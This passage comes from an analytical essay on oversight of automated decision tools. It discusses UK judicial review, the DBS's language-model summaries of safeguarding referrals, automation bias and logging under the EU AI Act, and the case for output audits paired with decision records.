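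The main difficulty is that courts leave authorities considerable freedom to choose their inquiries. Even when further inquiries would have been sensible, a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with what it had found out. Huq cites the legal scholar Paul Craig, who questions whether this standard is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it is, because information about a system can be so important that a decision made without it is irrational. This argument is plausible for a tool that nobody has tested, but much less clear for one that has passed a superficial test.

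An output audit would be directly relevant here because it can show how often the system makes mistakes. But a claimant would also need to show how much officials relied on the system, which again requires records of their decisions. The duty to inquire does not require a log of overrides or a record of the time spent on each case.

### Summaries of safeguarding referrals

The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), a British public body, decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a tool that the DBS disclosed in an official register of government algorithms in October 2026. The tool uses language models to summarise the evidence in each online referral, with citations, and the caseworker sees the summary on opening the case. The summary can affect what the caseworker notices,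 although it does not recommend any action.

The DBS says caseworkers still review the evidence and make all decisions. About 16 people handle roughly 1,200 cases a month, or three or four a day each. If they did little else, they would have about two hours per case, so lack of time doesn't obviously stop them from reading the evidence. The DBS still lists over-reliance on the summaries as a risk. Its safeguards include training, a requirement to review the source material and management checks.

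Illingworth is most concerned about omissions. A summary can be accurate about the pages it covers but leave out the page that matters, and a caseworker who relies on it could wrongly close the case. Someone the DBS intends to bar gets eight weeks to respond and can point out mistakes, but when the DBS wrongly closes a case, there may be nobody who knows enough to object.

Before using the tool more widely, the DBS tested it on fabricated data, 15 redacted training cases and about 140 real ones. Suppose the tool's summaries leave out something crucial in 1% of cases. Even testers who caught every such omission would have about a 24% chance (0.99¹⁴⁰) of finding none in 140 cases. With 1,200 cases a month, about 12 summaries would have such an omission.

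How many of these led to wrong decisions would depend on whether caseworkers read the original documents. Logs of which documents they opened, and for how long, would help show whether they did. The DBS could also have some caseworkers assess randomly chosen cases without the summary, which would give it direct evidence of the tool's influence as well as its accuracy.

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

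Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or override the output. The design must also enable those people to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls "automation bias". Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

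Awareness may not change much, since Polish officials hesitated to override profiling software they already criticised. The duty to give people authority addresses that hesitation more directly.

The Act goes further than the other three laws on records. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and organisations that use them must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. But for most systems, the Act doesn't explicitly require these logs to include the person's final decision, the time she spent or her reasons. A log of the software's outputs alone would only make an output audit easier.

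These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but do not yet apply. Lawmakers postponed them in a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

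### The practical case for output audits

An output audit can take place before the software affects anyone. Records of how officials use a tool don't exist until they start using it, and by then a faulty tool may already have harmed people. New York's rule lets an employer that plans to use a tool for the first time rely on an audit with test data or with data from other employers. In the humanities case, somebody could have tried the DEI question on a few dozen grants and noticed the strange answers.

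Such audits are also easy to repeat. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that automates the tests New York requires. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) includes scripts that anyone can use to reproduce all its figures from public data, with one command for each step. An auditor can run the same tests whenever a vendor changes its model and compare the results. The Dane County trial, by contrast, took years and needed a court's cooperation.

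A cheap audit is useful only if its data resemble the cases the tool will handle. Random scores can give any software excellent impact ratios. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* also finds that a threshold for flagging bias worked poorly on data unlike those used to set it, and recommends setting a new threshold for each deployment.

A law could require an output audit before use and a simple record of decisions afterwards. For each case, the organisation would keep the recommendation, the final decision and a short reason for any override. For a small random sample, it would also record what staff decided without seeing the recommendation. The sample would take some staff time, and agencies may be reluctant to withhold a tool they believe protects people. But a DBS caseworker, for example, could assess the case without the summary and then read it before the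 decision took effect, which would preserve whatever protection the summary offers.
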